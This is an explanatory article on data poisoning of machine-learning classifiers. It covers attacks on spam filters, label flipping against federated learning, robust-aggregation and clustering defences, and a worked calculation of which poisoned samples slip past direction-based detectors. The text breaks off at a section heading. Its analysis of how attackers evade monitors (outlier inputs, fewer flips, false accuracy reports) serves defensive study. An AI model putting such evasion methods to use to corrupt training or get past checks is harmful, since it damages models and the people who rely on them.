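# Why stealthy data poisoning keeps the original labels

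## What a poisoner can change and what a defender can see

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts part of the data used to train a machine-learning model, rather than altering the finished model. The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first known attack of this kind to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. It also lists real-world cases. Users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016. Around the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter, and someone submitted near-copies of a ransomware program to the scanning service VirusTotal so that it would misclassify the whole family. All of these systems kept learning from data that outsiders could submit.

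Most research on poisoning concerns classifiers, which learn from labelled samples. Each sample pairs an input, such as an email, with a label that names its class, such as "spam" or "ham" (legitimate mail). In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) describe the model as a list of numbers, its parameters, which a computer uses to answer questions like whether a picture contains a cat. Wrong answers increase a number called the loss. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training repeatedly computes the gradient and changes the parameters slightly in the opposite direction.

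A data poisoner can influence training only through a sample's input or its label. The loss compares the model's answer with the recorded label, so the gradient depends on both. Changing the label pushes the model towards a different answer. If the poisoner changes only the input, training still pushes the model towards the original answer but ties that answer to different features.

### Four ways to poison a sample

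*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by whether the attacker alters the label, the input or both. To understand concealment, it also helps to ask whether an altered input still looks ordinary. An altered email, for example, could pass for normal mail or look unlike anything anyone has ever sent. Combining this distinction with whether the label was changed gives four cases, shown here for an attack on a spam filter.

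| | Input typical of the data | Input far from the data |
|---|---|---|
| **Label kept** | Spam that mentions a few words from a rival's bid | Spam that contains an entire dictionary |
| **Label changed** | Ordinary spam that someone reports as "not spam" | A message stuffed with every word of the advertising trade, recorded as ham |

Both examples in the top row come from 2008, when Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a popular open-source filter. They gave their attacker no control over labels: every attack email entered the training set as spam. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it turns up in spam and in ham. Before some smoothing, the score of a word is

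$$\text{score} = \frac{s}{s + h}$$

where $s$ is the share of spam emails that contain the word and $h$ is the share of ham emails that do. Take a collection of 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham emails, and a word that occurs in 5 of the first and 50 of the second. Its score is 0.09, strongly ham. Now add 101 spam emails that all contain the word. The score rises to 0.68, although those emails make up only 1% of the collection. Most words are rare, which is why so few messages can do so much.

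The dictionary attack does this to 98,568 English words at once by including them all in every message. A variant that used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail when attack messages made up 1% of the training set. The attack is crude, since attack emails that made up 2% of the messages contained more than six times as many words as the entire original collection.

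The focused attack is much harder to notice. It targets a single email that the attacker expects the victim to receive, such as a competitor's bid. The attack messages need only contain words likely to appear in that email, such as the names of companies, products and employees, and they can also carry ordinary advertising. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in the target email, the filter's classification changed for 60% of targets.

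Spammers are known to change the labels on ordinary spam. Web mail providers let users vote on what is spam, and in *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied the fraudulent "not spam" reports that spammers filed from accounts they had taken over. Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, describes the same tactic against Google's classifier. The text of these messages is typical of spam, and only the label is false.

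The last cell of the table is hypothetical because Nelson and colleagues ruled out ham labels for their attacker. They noted that ham-labelled attack emails could be more powerful, since they could get spam into the inbox rather than only keep good mail out.

### A kept label need not be a correct one

The dictionary message is bizarre, but it is correctly labelled as spam. Nelson and colleagues point out that a victim who labelled the mail by hand would also label the attack messages as spam, "because they genuinely are spam".

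Suppose instead that an attacker replaces the text of a spam email, sentence by sentence, with the minutes of an office meeting, but leaves the recorded label as "spam". At some point no reader would agree with that label, and the sample has become mislabelled. The same happens when an attacker repaints a photograph of a dog until it shows a cat or nothing recognisable.

The training algorithm uses a sample's current text and label, not its history. A set of meeting minutes labeled "spam" therefore produces the same gradient whether the attacker edited the text or flipped the label. If a detector can distinguish poisoning with kept labels from poisoning with flipped ones, the difference must come from where the poisoned inputs lie in the input space.

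The literature uses "clean-label" in three senses. NIST uses it for attacks in which the attacker controls the training examples but not their labels, as when someone submits a malware file and antivirus software labels it. Zhao and colleagues use it for any attack that changes the input and preserves the label. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) uses it more strictly, for poisoned images that still look like the originals and so appear to be correctly labeled. Only this stricter sense implies that a person could look at the sample and accept it. "Clean-label poisoning" is best reserved for this sense, and "original-label poisoning" for the wider class, in which the label stays the same however the input changes.

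### Who is looking

How well any of this hides depends on what the defender has access to.

A defender who can read the data has the most information for detecting poisoning. People can check each message against its label, and software can search for outliers. NIST says most data cleaning relies on the fact that poisoned samples typically differ from regular ones. A person can spot ordinary spam labeled "ham", but any test that looks only at inputs will miss it. The dictionary email is an obvious outlier, though it would get past a reader who asks only whether it is spam.

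Other defenders only measure the finished model's accuracy. According to NIST, accuracy and similar metrics usually expose an attack that degrades the whole model. But by then the model is already damaged, and a drop in accuracy doesn't show which samples caused it. A focused attack might not change the accuracy at all, because it makes the model misclassify only one email.

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence, Reject On Negative Impact, that measures how each email affects a spam filter's accuracy. It trains small filters with and without the email and discards the email if it makes the filter noticeably worse on held-out mail. In a preliminary test, it caught every dictionary attack message and raised no false alarms. Each attack message reduced the number of ham messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, out of a validation set of 50 emails, while the worst ordinary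 spam message reduced it by 4.4. The defence failed against the focused attack because that attack affects an email that has not yet arrived. It also requires access to the individual samples, which not every defender has.

### When the server receives only updates

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) gave the name federated learning to training on data that stays where it is, such as on people's phones. In each round, a central server sends the current model to some of the clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back only the change in the parameters, called the update. The server averages the updates, usually giving more weight to clients with more data, and adds the result to the shared model.

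An update is a long list of numbers, so it is also a vector, with a length and a direction. The length is its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. To compare the directions of two updates $a$ and $b$, defenders use cosine similarity, $\cos(a,b) = a \cdot b \,/\, (\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert)$, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. The updates (3, 4) and (6, 8) have norms of 5 and 10 and a cosine similarity of 1: same direction, twice the length. Distance mixes the two properties:

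$$\lVert a-b\rVert^2 = \lVert a\rVert^2 + \lVert b\rVert^2 - 2\,\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert\cos(a,b)$$

An update can lie far from its neighbours because it points in a different direction, because it is too long, or both. A test that checks only direction will miss an update that is only too long.

Plain averaging offers no protection. Blanchard and colleagues proved that one malicious participant who knows the other updates can make the average equal any vector by sending an update that cancels the rest. Choosing the single update closest to all the others does not help much, because one attacker can send an enormous update that drags the centre away while an accomplice sends an update at the new centre, which the rule then picks. Their own rule, Krum, ignores distant updates by scoring each update on the sum of squared distances to its nearest neighbours only. It keeps the update with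 the lowest total.

Rules of this kind are called robust aggregation rules. Practitioners tend to prefer Multi-Krum, which averages several of the lowest-scoring updates instead of keeping one. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof of its robustness, assuming that attackers are in the minority. They showed that the squared distance between Multi-Krum's output and the average of the honest updates is at most some multiple of the honest updates' mean squared distance from that average. When two of ten updates are malicious and Multi-Krum averages eight, their formulas put the worst-case multiple between 1.3 and 4.4, and no rule could get it below a third.

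The more the honest clients disagree, the further an attacker can pull the result within the guarantee. How much they disagree depends on their data. If every client draws samples from the same distribution, the data are IID (independent and identically distributed), and honest updates scatter around a common direction. Blanchard and colleagues assume this in their proof. Real clients' data rarely fit this assumption, and McMahan and colleagues call unbalanced, non-IID data a defining characteristic of the federated setting. For example, one standard test collection is handwriting split by writer, and writers form their letters differently. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) explains that such differences make honest updates point in different directions. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and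 colleagues, 2025) accordingly lists non-IID data among the things that undermine robust aggregation.

Goldblum and colleagues describe secure aggregation, in which clients mask their updates cryptographically so that the server can recover only the combined result. This protects privacy but prevents the operator from screening individual updates, so the operator can again only measure the model's accuracy.

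### Why keep the labels if nobody reads them?

*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) examined what a server can check when it does receive individual updates. It can add one client's update to the shared model and test the accuracy, or it can compare distances between updates. The simplest attack, which sent an exaggerated update aimed at one misclassification, failed both checks. A version that alternated between the malicious goal and ordinary training produced a model about as accurate as the shared one, and with an added limit on distance, its update fell within the range of the honest ones. Krum selected the alternating attacker's update in 26 of 40 rounds. In these attacks, known as model poisoning, the malicious client writes its update directly. A data poisoner has less freedom, because the attacker controls only the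 training data and the ordinary training program computes the update.

When people check the training set, an attacker has an obvious reason to keep the labels plausible. In the 2019 revision of their paper, Bhagoji and colleagues concluded that an attacker in federated learning doesn't need to make poisoned samples look right, because the data never leave the client.

Some published federated attacks keep the original labels and put considerable effort into altering the inputs, although by that reasoning the attacker should just flip labels, which takes almost no effort. In some cases the altered inputs are so far from normal data that any inspector would reject them, so the motive there cannot be to pass inspection. If keeping the labels makes sense at all, it must be because of how it affects the updates. Flipped labels push updates in a recognisable direction, which many defences look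 for. A distorted input with its original label might avoid that direction, but it might also produce an update of unusual length, which a server that measures distance would detect just as well.

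## Label flipping in federated learning and the direction it leaves

Label flipping is the obvious way to attack a server that never sees the data. The attacker picks a source class and a target class, such as cats and dogs, and relabels the cats as dogs on every client they control. Those clients then run the normal training program and send the server the resulting updates. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) point out in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* that the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model or other people's data, or to tamper with any software.

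If the attack works, the shared model misclassifies cats as dogs and otherwise behaves normally. But the false labels also change the update in a predictable place, which we can find with a little calculus.

### Why two neurons change direction

The output layer of a classifier has one neuron for each class. It receives the feature vector $a$, the list of numbers to which the earlier layers have reduced the input. Neuron $i$ computes a score $o_i = w_i \cdot a + b_i$ from its own weights $w_i$ and bias $b_i$. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

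$$p_i = \frac{e^{o_i}}{\sum_j e^{o_j}}$$

Write the label as a list $y$, with a 1 for the class it names and a 0 for every other class. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelled class $c$. Putting the softmax formula into it gives

$$L = -\log p_c = -o_c + \log \sum_j e^{o_j}$$

Now differentiate with respect to the score $o_i$. The first term contributes −1 at the labelled neuron and nothing elsewhere. The second contributes $e^{o_i} / \sum_j e^{o_j}$, which is just $p_i$. Together they give

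$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_i} = p_i - y_i$$

In *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022) call $p_i - y_i$ the neuron's error and build their defence on it. The error lies between −1 and 0 at the labelled neuron and between 0 and 1 at the others. The gradient for a neuron's weights is its error times the feature vector, $(p_i - y_i)\,a$. Training steps against the gradient, so it moves the labelled neuron's weights towards the feature vector and every other neuron's weights away from it.

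Suppose a ten-class model is given a photograph of a cat and assigns "cat" a probability of 0.7 and "dog" 0.2. With the correct label, the errors are −0.3 at the cat neuron and +0.2 at the dog neuron. With the label flipped to "dog", they are +0.7 and −0.8. Both signs reverse, and the other eight errors don't change. At each of the two neurons, the honest and flipped errors differ by 1 whatever the model predicts. As the shared model gets better at recognising cats, the honest errors shrink towards zero while the flipped ones approach +1 and −1, so the attacker stands out more.

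A sample that keeps its label also keeps these signs, however strange its input.

### One client, trained twice

Jebreel and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained one client's copy of ResNet-18, an image network with about 11 million parameters, once with the original labels and once with the client's cats relabelled as dogs. They then compared the gradients behind the two updates, first over the whole model and then over parts of the output layer.

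| Part of the model | Length, honest | Length, flipped | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 351,123 | 351,107 | 0.41° |
| Output layer | 72.94 | 100.23 | 69.19° |
| Cat and dog neurons | 23.38 | 64.43 | 115° |
| Other eight neurons | 55.30 | 65.95 | 18° |

At the cat and dog neurons, the flipped update is almost three times as long as the honest one and points partly against it, at an angle of more than 90°. At the other eight neurons, the two updates point in almost the same direction. Their directions differ slightly because the client takes many training steps, and the two copies of the model are no longer identical after the first.

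These figures are a bit rough. The lengths in the last two rows should combine to give the length of the output layer, but they come to about 60 and 92 instead of 73 and 100. These gaps are too small to change the pattern.

The flip is practically invisible over the whole model. The two updates differ in length by 16 in 351,000, and the 0.41° angle between them corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.99997. As the table shows, this is because the output layer's part of the update is very short compared with the whole, so its 69° turn alone would rotate the full update by less than 0.02°. ResNet-18's output layer has 5,130 parameters, and only about a thousand of them belong to the two relevant neurons.

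Most of the 0.41° must therefore come from the earlier layers, where the disagreement about cats is spread across many parameters. Jebreel and colleagues explain that the error at an early neuron mixes the errors of all the layers after it. Early layers also tend to detect features such as edges and textures, which cats share with everything else, and many parameters in a large network are redundant. A rule such as Multi-Krum, which measures distance over the whole update, therefore receives almost no usable signal.

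Attackers are easier to detect in a small model. When Jebreel and colleagues used a network with 22,000 parameters to classify MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the whole updates of attackers and honest clients fell into clearly separate groups. With ResNet-18, the whole updates overlapped, and the two groups differed clearly only in the output layer.

### Throwing out a cluster

A real server can't train the same client twice, so it has only one update from each client. It must identify the clients that have been flipping labels by comparing these updates, without information about which classes are under attack.

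The defence that Jebreel and colleagues propose first identifies the source and target classes. For each output neuron, the server adds up the lengths of all the clients' gradients, then picks the two neurons with the largest totals. The reasoning is that honest clients and attackers agree about most classes, so the errors there shrink as the model improves, but they keep pushing the model in opposite directions on the source and target classes, so those errors stay large.

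The server then takes only the gradients of these two neurons and sorts the clients into two clusters with k-means, a standard method that groups points around a chosen number of centres. To decide which cluster is malicious, it gives each a score:

$$\text{score} = \text{share of clients in the cluster} \times \text{average widest angle}$$

A client's widest angle is the angle between its gradient and that of the least similar client in its cluster. If 14 honest clients have an average widest angle of 60° and 6 attackers have one of 30°, the scores are 0.7 × 60 = 42 and 0.3 × 30 = 9. The server discards the cluster with the lower score and averages the rest. Attackers usually end up in the tighter cluster because they share the same goal, so the server can identify them even when they make up half of the clients.

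K-means with two centres always returns two clusters, so the server discards one even when every participant is honest. This did little harm in the tests. Without attackers, accuracy on the source class was about as stable during training as with plain averaging.

With IID data on CIFAR-10, the defence excluded every attacker and kept every honest client, even with half the clients malicious. Multi-Krum and two rules based on medians and trimmed averages got steadily worse as the number of attackers grew. The results on MNIST are less informative because even plain averaging held up well there with IID data. The journal version, *LFighter* by Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2024), gave the method the name that later comparisons use.

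Tolpegin and colleagues had examined the output layer two years earlier with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. Their server picks a class it suspects of being the source, collects the parameters of that class's output neuron from every update over many rounds, rescales them, and plots them along the two main directions. On CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, the malicious updates formed a visibly separate cluster, even when only 2% of the clients were malicious. A server that doesn't know the source class has to repeat the procedure for every class. Tolpegin and colleagues tested the method only on IID data.

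### Looking for accomplices

Other defences look for clients that are suspiciously similar to one another, regardless of what a wrong label looks like. They target sybils, which are fake clients that a single attacker creates to gain more influence.

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, showed that a label-flipping attack can succeed with only two sybils. They trained a digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding a single digit. Adding one malicious client with 1s labelled as 7s made the model classify 35.9% of 1s as 7s. A second raised that to 96.2%, because two clients were now training on the false label and only one on the true label. Accuracy on the other nine digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%.

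Their defence, FoolsGold, compares the directions of clients' updates in the output layer. It can add up each client's past updates first, because two sybils may not look much alike in a single noisy round. It finds each client's highest cosine similarity to any other client, and the closer that is to 1, the less weight the client gets. An adjustment protects honest clients that resemble an attacker. Fung and colleagues chose direction over distance because an attacker can easily rescale an update but cannot change its direction without weakening the attack.

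FoolsGold even worked against 990 sybils with only ten honest clients. It did worst against a single attacker, because there are no other attackers' updates for that attacker's to resemble. Fung and colleagues also considered sybils that add random noise to one update and subtract the same noise from another. The two updates no longer look alike, but the noise cancels when the server adds them up. The attacker has to write the updates directly to do this, which a data poisoner can't.

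Honest clients can resemble each other too. When Jebreel and colleagues ran FoolsGold on MNIST with IID data, the attack succeeded almost every time, because the honest clients' output layers were so similar that FoolsGold penalized them instead of the attackers. Fung and colleagues had reported attack rates below 1% on MNIST for every mixture of data they tried, including IID data. Their tests used 10 honest clients and 5 sybils, while Jebreel and colleagues used 100 clients in total, which may account for some of the difference. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs are more varied, FoolsGold worked well with IID data and much worse with non-IID data.

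Awan, Luo and Li (2021), in *CONTRA*, tested how the older defences perform when clients hold different proportions of each class. They divided the data among 100 clients with a Dirichlet distribution, a common way to simulate such differences. Its parameter α sets how much the clients differ. In these tests, an α of 1,000 gave nearly IID data and 0.05 left most clients with hardly more than one class. At α = 1, the clouds in Tolpegin and colleagues' PCA plots overlapped so much that no clustering method could have separated them. With 10% malicious clients, Krum let through 38% of the targeted errors on non-IID data, compared with 14% on IID data. FoolsGold stopped most of the errors but reduced accuracy because it penalised honest clients.

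CONTRA keeps the idea of FoolsGold but averages each client's highest similarities instead of using only the top one. It also gives each client a reputation, and clients with a bad one are less likely to take part in later rounds. Across all the label-flipping tests, it reduced the average rate of targeted errors from FoolsGold's 3.2% to 0.9% and raised accuracy from 76.3% to 80.8%. But like FoolsGold, it is weak against a single attacker. With one attacker instead of 20, the rate of targeted errors rose from 1.9% to 8.43%. Adding Multi-Krum lowered it to 2.7%, but the model in that test had only an output layer, without the millions of irrelevant parameters that usually make Multi-Krum less effective.

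*FL-Defender* (Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer, 2022) combines several of these ideas. The server computes the output-layer cosine similarity between every pair of clients, compresses the results with PCA, and finds the centre of the compressed points. Over successive rounds, clients whose points repeatedly lie in a different direction from the centre lose influence, and those in the bottom quarter have none. The method assumes that at most 20% of clients are malicious. Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer defend this assumption with the example of Google's phone keyboard, where an attacker would need to take over an enormous number of devices to control even a small percentage.

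The experiment used CIFAR-10 and 20 clients, four of which relabelled dogs as cats. With non-IID data, the model took 16.6% of dogs for cats under FL-Defender, 25.5% under FoolsGold, 29.6% under plain averaging and 51.5% under Multi-Krum. Multi-Krum was worse than no defence because it excluded honest clients and kept attackers. The attack explains only part of these errors. Without it, the model still took 14.9% of dogs for cats under plain averaging, because the two are hard to tell apart in tiny photographs.

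### When honest clients disagree

Non-IID data makes all of these methods less reliable, and the formula $p_i - y_i$ helps explain why. For an honest client with no cats, $y_i$ is 0 at the cat neuron for every sample, so the error there is always positive and the client's update only pushes the cat score down. The same is true of an attacker who has relabelled all its cats as dogs. The attacker's update to the dog neuron also resembles that of an honest client with many dogs. Some difference remains because the attacker's feature vectors come from cats, but when clients hold different classes, reversed signs alone are not enough to identify an attacker.

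Jebreel and colleagues saw this when they gave each client a single digit. Four of the ten clients with 7s relabelled them as 1s, and their updates were very close to those of the honest clients with 1s. For such extreme cases, they use a different procedure. The server uses a clustering method that determines the number of groups itself, then checks which output neuron dominates in each group. If two groups have the same dominant neuron, it treats the smaller one as malicious. This worked in their tests and excluded no honest clients. But the server has to know which kind of data the clients have, which it can learn by looking at a plot of the gradients, asking the clients or checking the signs of the bias gradients. The procedure also requires that there be fewer attackers than honest clients with the target class.

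For milder differences, with α = 1 on CIFAR-10, Jebreel and colleagues reported that their defence held up at every share of attackers they tested. Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *AntiFLipper*, reported much worse results for this defence using the same network, number of clients and value of α, with 40% of clients malicious. They also tested FLTrust, in which the server trains on a small trusted dataset and favours clients whose updates point in the same direction as the server's own update. The table shows the share of attackers that each method excluded and, in brackets, the share of honest clients it wrongly excluded.

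| Method | IID | Moderate skew (α = 1) | Strong skew (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFighter | 100% (0%) | 46% (8%) | 21% (28%) |
| Multi-Krum | 100% (17%) | 75% (33%) | not tested |
| FLTrust | 79% (50%) | 92% (44%) | 58% (53%) |
| AntiFLipper | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 96% (0%) |

Under strong skew, LFighter was more likely to exclude an honest client than an attacker.

The test disadvantaged LFighter in one respect, because the attackers swapped all ten labels in pairs instead of flipping one class to another. This affected every output neuron, but LFighter examined only two. Changing every label also disturbs the model much more than changing one class, which probably explains why Multi-Krum found every attacker with IID data even though it had struggled in the earlier experiments. The comparison shows that LFighter depends on the attacker flipping labels in the expected way, but it doesn't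 overturn the original result for a single pair of classes.

AntiFLipper uses two signals. The first is the direction of each client's change to the output layer. The server takes the median of all the clients' changes, parameter by parameter, and flags clients whose change points in an unusually different direction from the median. The second is each client's report of how accurately the shared model predicts its labels, class by class. An attacker who reports honestly on flipped labels will report low accuracy. The server allows for some classes being harder than others.

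Rahman and colleagues also tested each signal separately. At moderate skew, checking only for the direction that flipped labels leave found all the attackers. At strong skew, the same check found 4% of them, because the honest updates had spread out so far that the attackers' updates no longer looked unusual, although the attackers were flipping labels just as before. AntiFLipper's good result at strong skew therefore depends almost entirely on the accuracy reports, which can be false. When attackers reported results for their original labels instead, AntiFLipper caught 1 out of 24.

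Checking updates against the server's own data also has limits. *FoggyTrust* (2026) divides clients into small groups and applies FLTrust-style scoring to each group separately. This improved protection against attackers who write their updates by hand, but not against label flipping on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The paper attributes this to flipped labels producing gradients that are still plausible and agree with one another. With only ten clients in a group instead of a hundred, a few malicious ones with high scores can do a lot of damage.

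### How much a flip achieves

An attacker can also become harder to detect by flipping fewer labels. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, LFighter found 17% of the attackers when they relabelled only a quarter of their samples. But these attacks did little damage. With plain averaging and no defence, the model reached 73.6% accuracy, compared with 44.2% when the attackers relabelled all their samples.

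*Federated Art Chase* (2026) reports a similar result for a model in which clients train only the final part and the rest is frozen. Relabelling circles as donuts had little effect unless the attackers relabelled most of the circles in the whole federation. With the earlier layers fixed, averaging the updates comes close to training on everybody's data at once, so the model learns the label that most of the circles have. Nguyen and colleagues also cite the argument that averaging can dilute flipped labels until they hardly matter.

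Tolpegin and colleagues found that the damage grows with the share of malicious clients. When 10% of clients relabelled dogs as cats, the share of dogs the model recognised fell by about 6 percentage points, and the other eight classes changed by less than 0.2 points in total. With 40%, the model recognised no dogs, and overall accuracy fell from 78.3% to 74.4%. Someone unaware of the attack might put that drop down to a bad training run.

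The damage also depends on when the attackers take part. When they stopped after 75 of the 200 rounds, the model recovered. On CIFAR-10, recognition of the source class was 12 points lower on average when at least one attacker took part in the final round than when none did. To cause lasting damage, an attacker has to keep sending incriminating updates until the end of training, which also gives defences such as FoolsGold a longer history to analyse.

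The strongest claim about the effect of a few flipped labels comes from centralised training. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, trained a classifier to recognise vehicles from recordings made at road junctions in Melbourne. Relabelling 48 trucks as cars, 0.5% of the dataset, caused the model to classify 95.7% of trucks as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

The attack was harder than the 0.5% suggests, because it relabelled about a quarter of the roughly 182 trucks in the training data. Cars made up 84% of the recordings, and a model trained on such imbalanced data is likely to classify an ambiguous truck as a car. This may be why relabelling a quarter of the class was enough here, when the circles needed a majority.

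Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. Dahme says that the clean model mistook almost no trucks for cars. Trucks were 2.7% of the data, so raising that error rate to 95.7% should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, unless the clean model was already misclassifying trucks in some other way. A model that always predicted "car" would have scored about 84%. For another run, Dahme lists 192 relabelled trucks, more than the training set contained. Each setting had only three runs, which is another reason for some caution about the exact rate.

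If an attack affects only one class, overall accuracy can't fall by more than that class's share of the test data. The limit is 10 percentage points for one of CIFAR-10's ten classes, and one point for a class that makes up a hundredth of the test data. A one-point drop is hard to distinguish from normal variation between training runs. A defender who watches only overall accuracy can therefore miss an attack that makes the model misclassify every example of a rare class.

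Counting the errors for each class separately would expose the trucks. A federated server can do this too, without examining any updates, if it has correctly labelled samples of every class to test the shared model on. Rahman and colleagues designed AntiFLipper to work without such samples because they can be hard to get when the labelled data has to stay with the clients.

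## One sample poisoned in three ways: a worked calculation

Flipping a label reverses the sign of the errors at two output neurons. An attacker who keeps the label and changes the input avoids this reversal but alters the gradient in other ways. We can work out these changes by hand in a small model.

The model sorts photographs into cats, dogs and birds. Its earlier layers reduce each photograph to a feature vector with three entries. The first is high for catlike pictures and the second for doglike ones. The third responds to something that clean photographs never contain, so it is zero for all of them. The output weights are (1, 0, 0) for the cat neuron, (0, 1, 0) for the dog neuron and (−1, −1, 0) for the bird neuron, and the biases are zero.

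An honest photograph of a cat has the feature vector (2, 0, 0). Multiplying it by the weights gives scores of 2, 0 and −2, and softmax turns these into probabilities:

$$e^{2} = 7.389,\quad e^{0} = 1,\quad e^{-2} = 0.135,\quad \text{total } 8.524 \;\Rightarrow\; p = (0.867,\ 0.117,\ 0.016)$$

The model classifies the sample correctly, but without full confidence. Subtracting 1 from the labelled neuron's probability gives errors of −0.133 for cat, +0.117 for dog and +0.016 for bird. Each neuron's gradient is its error times the feature vector, so only the weights on the first feature have a nonzero gradient, with entries of −0.266, +0.235 and +0.032. The length of the full gradient is 0.36.

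### The flip, the lookalike and the outlier

An attacker could poison this sample in three ways.

- **The flip** leaves the photograph alone and changes its label to "dog".
- **The lookalike** keeps the label "cat" but repaints the photograph until the model sees a typical dog, with the feature vector (0, 2, 0).
- **The outlier** also keeps the label "cat", but moves the input to (0, 0, 5), where there is no honest data.

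The table compares their output-weight gradients with those of an honest cat and an honest dog.

| Sample | Errors (cat, dog, bird) | Length | Cosine with honest cat | Cosine with honest dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest cat | −0.133, +0.117, +0.016 | 0.36 | 1 | 0 |
| Honest dog | +0.117, −0.133, +0.016 | 0.36 | 0 | 1 |
| Flip | +0.867, −0.883, +0.016 | 2.47 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Lookalike | −0.883, +0.867, +0.016 | 2.47 | 0 | −0.99 |
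| Outlier | −0.667, +0.333, +0.333 | 4.08 | 0 | 0 |

The cosines follow a simple rule. If $\delta$ is a sample's list of errors and $a$ its feature vector, the gradient $G$ has the entries $\delta_i a_j$. The dot product of two such gradients is the dot product of the errors times the dot product of the feature vectors, so

$$\cos(G, G') = \cos(\delta, \delta') \times \cos(a, a'), \qquad \lVert G\rVert = \lVert \delta\rVert \, \lVert a\rVert$$

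Two gradients can oppose each other only if their errors or their feature vectors do. The flip has the same feature vector as the honest cat and nearly opposite errors, so the gradients point in almost exactly opposite directions. (Updates point against the gradient, but reversing both vectors leaves the angle between them unchanged.)

The lookalike's gradient is the same as that of an honest dog relabelled as a cat, and it opposes the honest dogs as strongly as the flip opposes the cats. Comparing the lookalike only with honest cats would miss this, because its signs match theirs at every neuron. Here, keeping the label only changed the class under attack from cats to dogs.

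Something similar happens with real images. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) overlaid pictures of coats on pictures of dresses and kept the label "dress". They added 100 such images to 10,800 clean pictures of dresses and coats and trained a linear model. The poisoned gradients were longer than the clean ones, and the cosine similarity between the two was negative. When the researchers retrained a small neural network on the same poison, the cosine similarity moved closer to −1 as the coat became more dominant in the image.

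The outlier avoids all this because its feature vector is perpendicular to every honest one. Their cosine is therefore zero, so the errors hardly matter.

### What each version does to the model

Suppose the server takes one training step of size 0.1 using only the poisoned gradient. The label flip lowers the model's confidence that an unpoisoned cat sample is a cat from 0.867 to 0.739. The lookalike causes the same drop in the model's confidence that an unpoisoned dog sample is a dog.

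After training on the outlier, the model's confidence that a clean photograph of a dog shows a dog falls only from 0.867 to 0.856. This drop comes entirely from the biases, because the only weights the outlier changed are those on the third feature, which is zero in clean photographs. The model's confidence that the outlier itself is a cat rises from 0.333 to 0.871, but nobody will ever show the model that kind of picture.

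The damage grows if real inputs contain a little of the unusual feature. For a dog at (0, 2, 1), the same step lowers the confidence from 0.867 to 0.791. So an attacker who uses outliers needs the poisoned region to overlap with the inputs they want to affect, and the gradients become less perpendicular as that overlap grows.

### Tests of direction

A test for clients that push the model in opposing directions detects the label flip if some clients have correctly labeled cats, and the lookalike if some have correctly labeled dogs, but it misses the outlier.

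A test that looks for any unusual direction can catch a gradient perpendicular to the honest ones. If every honest client has equal numbers of cats and dogs, their gradients all point the same way, and an outlier at 90° to them is conspicuous even though it doesn't point in the opposite direction. If each client has only cats or only dogs, the honest cat and dog gradients are also at 90° to each other, so the outlier's angle is ordinary. A perpendicular gradient is therefore hidden from this test only when honest clients differ, which is also when detectors for flipped labels work poorly.

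Bias gradients are another possible signal. Jebreel and colleagues mention an earlier defence that analyses the output layer's biases, although its tests covered only IID data and clients that wrote their updates directly. The gradient for a bias is the neuron's error and doesn't involve the feature vector, so moving the input can't make it perpendicular. The outlier's bias gradient has a cosine of 0.92 with the honest cat's, and the lookalike's has 0.996, so a check for reversed signs would accept both as cats. The flip's cosine is −0.99, but an honest dog's is −0.98, so the check also requires knowing what data each client has.

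FoolsGold penalises clients for resembling each other and doesn't depend on signs. Two attackers who use the same outlier send gradients with a cosine of 1, as do two who use the same flip. Outliers in different unused directions would be perpendicular to each other and to the honest data, whereas attackers who flip cat labels must all start with cat examples.

FoolsGold has an optional filter that could make the defense less effective. To stop attackers from hiding behind irrelevant parameters, it gives each output weight an importance based on its size in the shared model. In the toy model, all the weights on the third feature start at zero, so the filter would give them no importance until the attack had made them larger. Fung and colleagues left the filter off in most of their experiments.

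LFighter might catch the outlier, though it was designed to detect label flips, because it clusters gradients by distance, which depends on length as well as direction. With eight honest clients that have equal numbers of cats and dogs, and two attackers that have only outliers, the defence would select the cat and dog neurons. There, the attackers' gradients would lie 3.7 from the honest ones, compared with 2.7 for flips. The defence would also tend to discard the two identical outliers because they form a very tight cluster, provided the honest clients vary a little.

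### Tests of length

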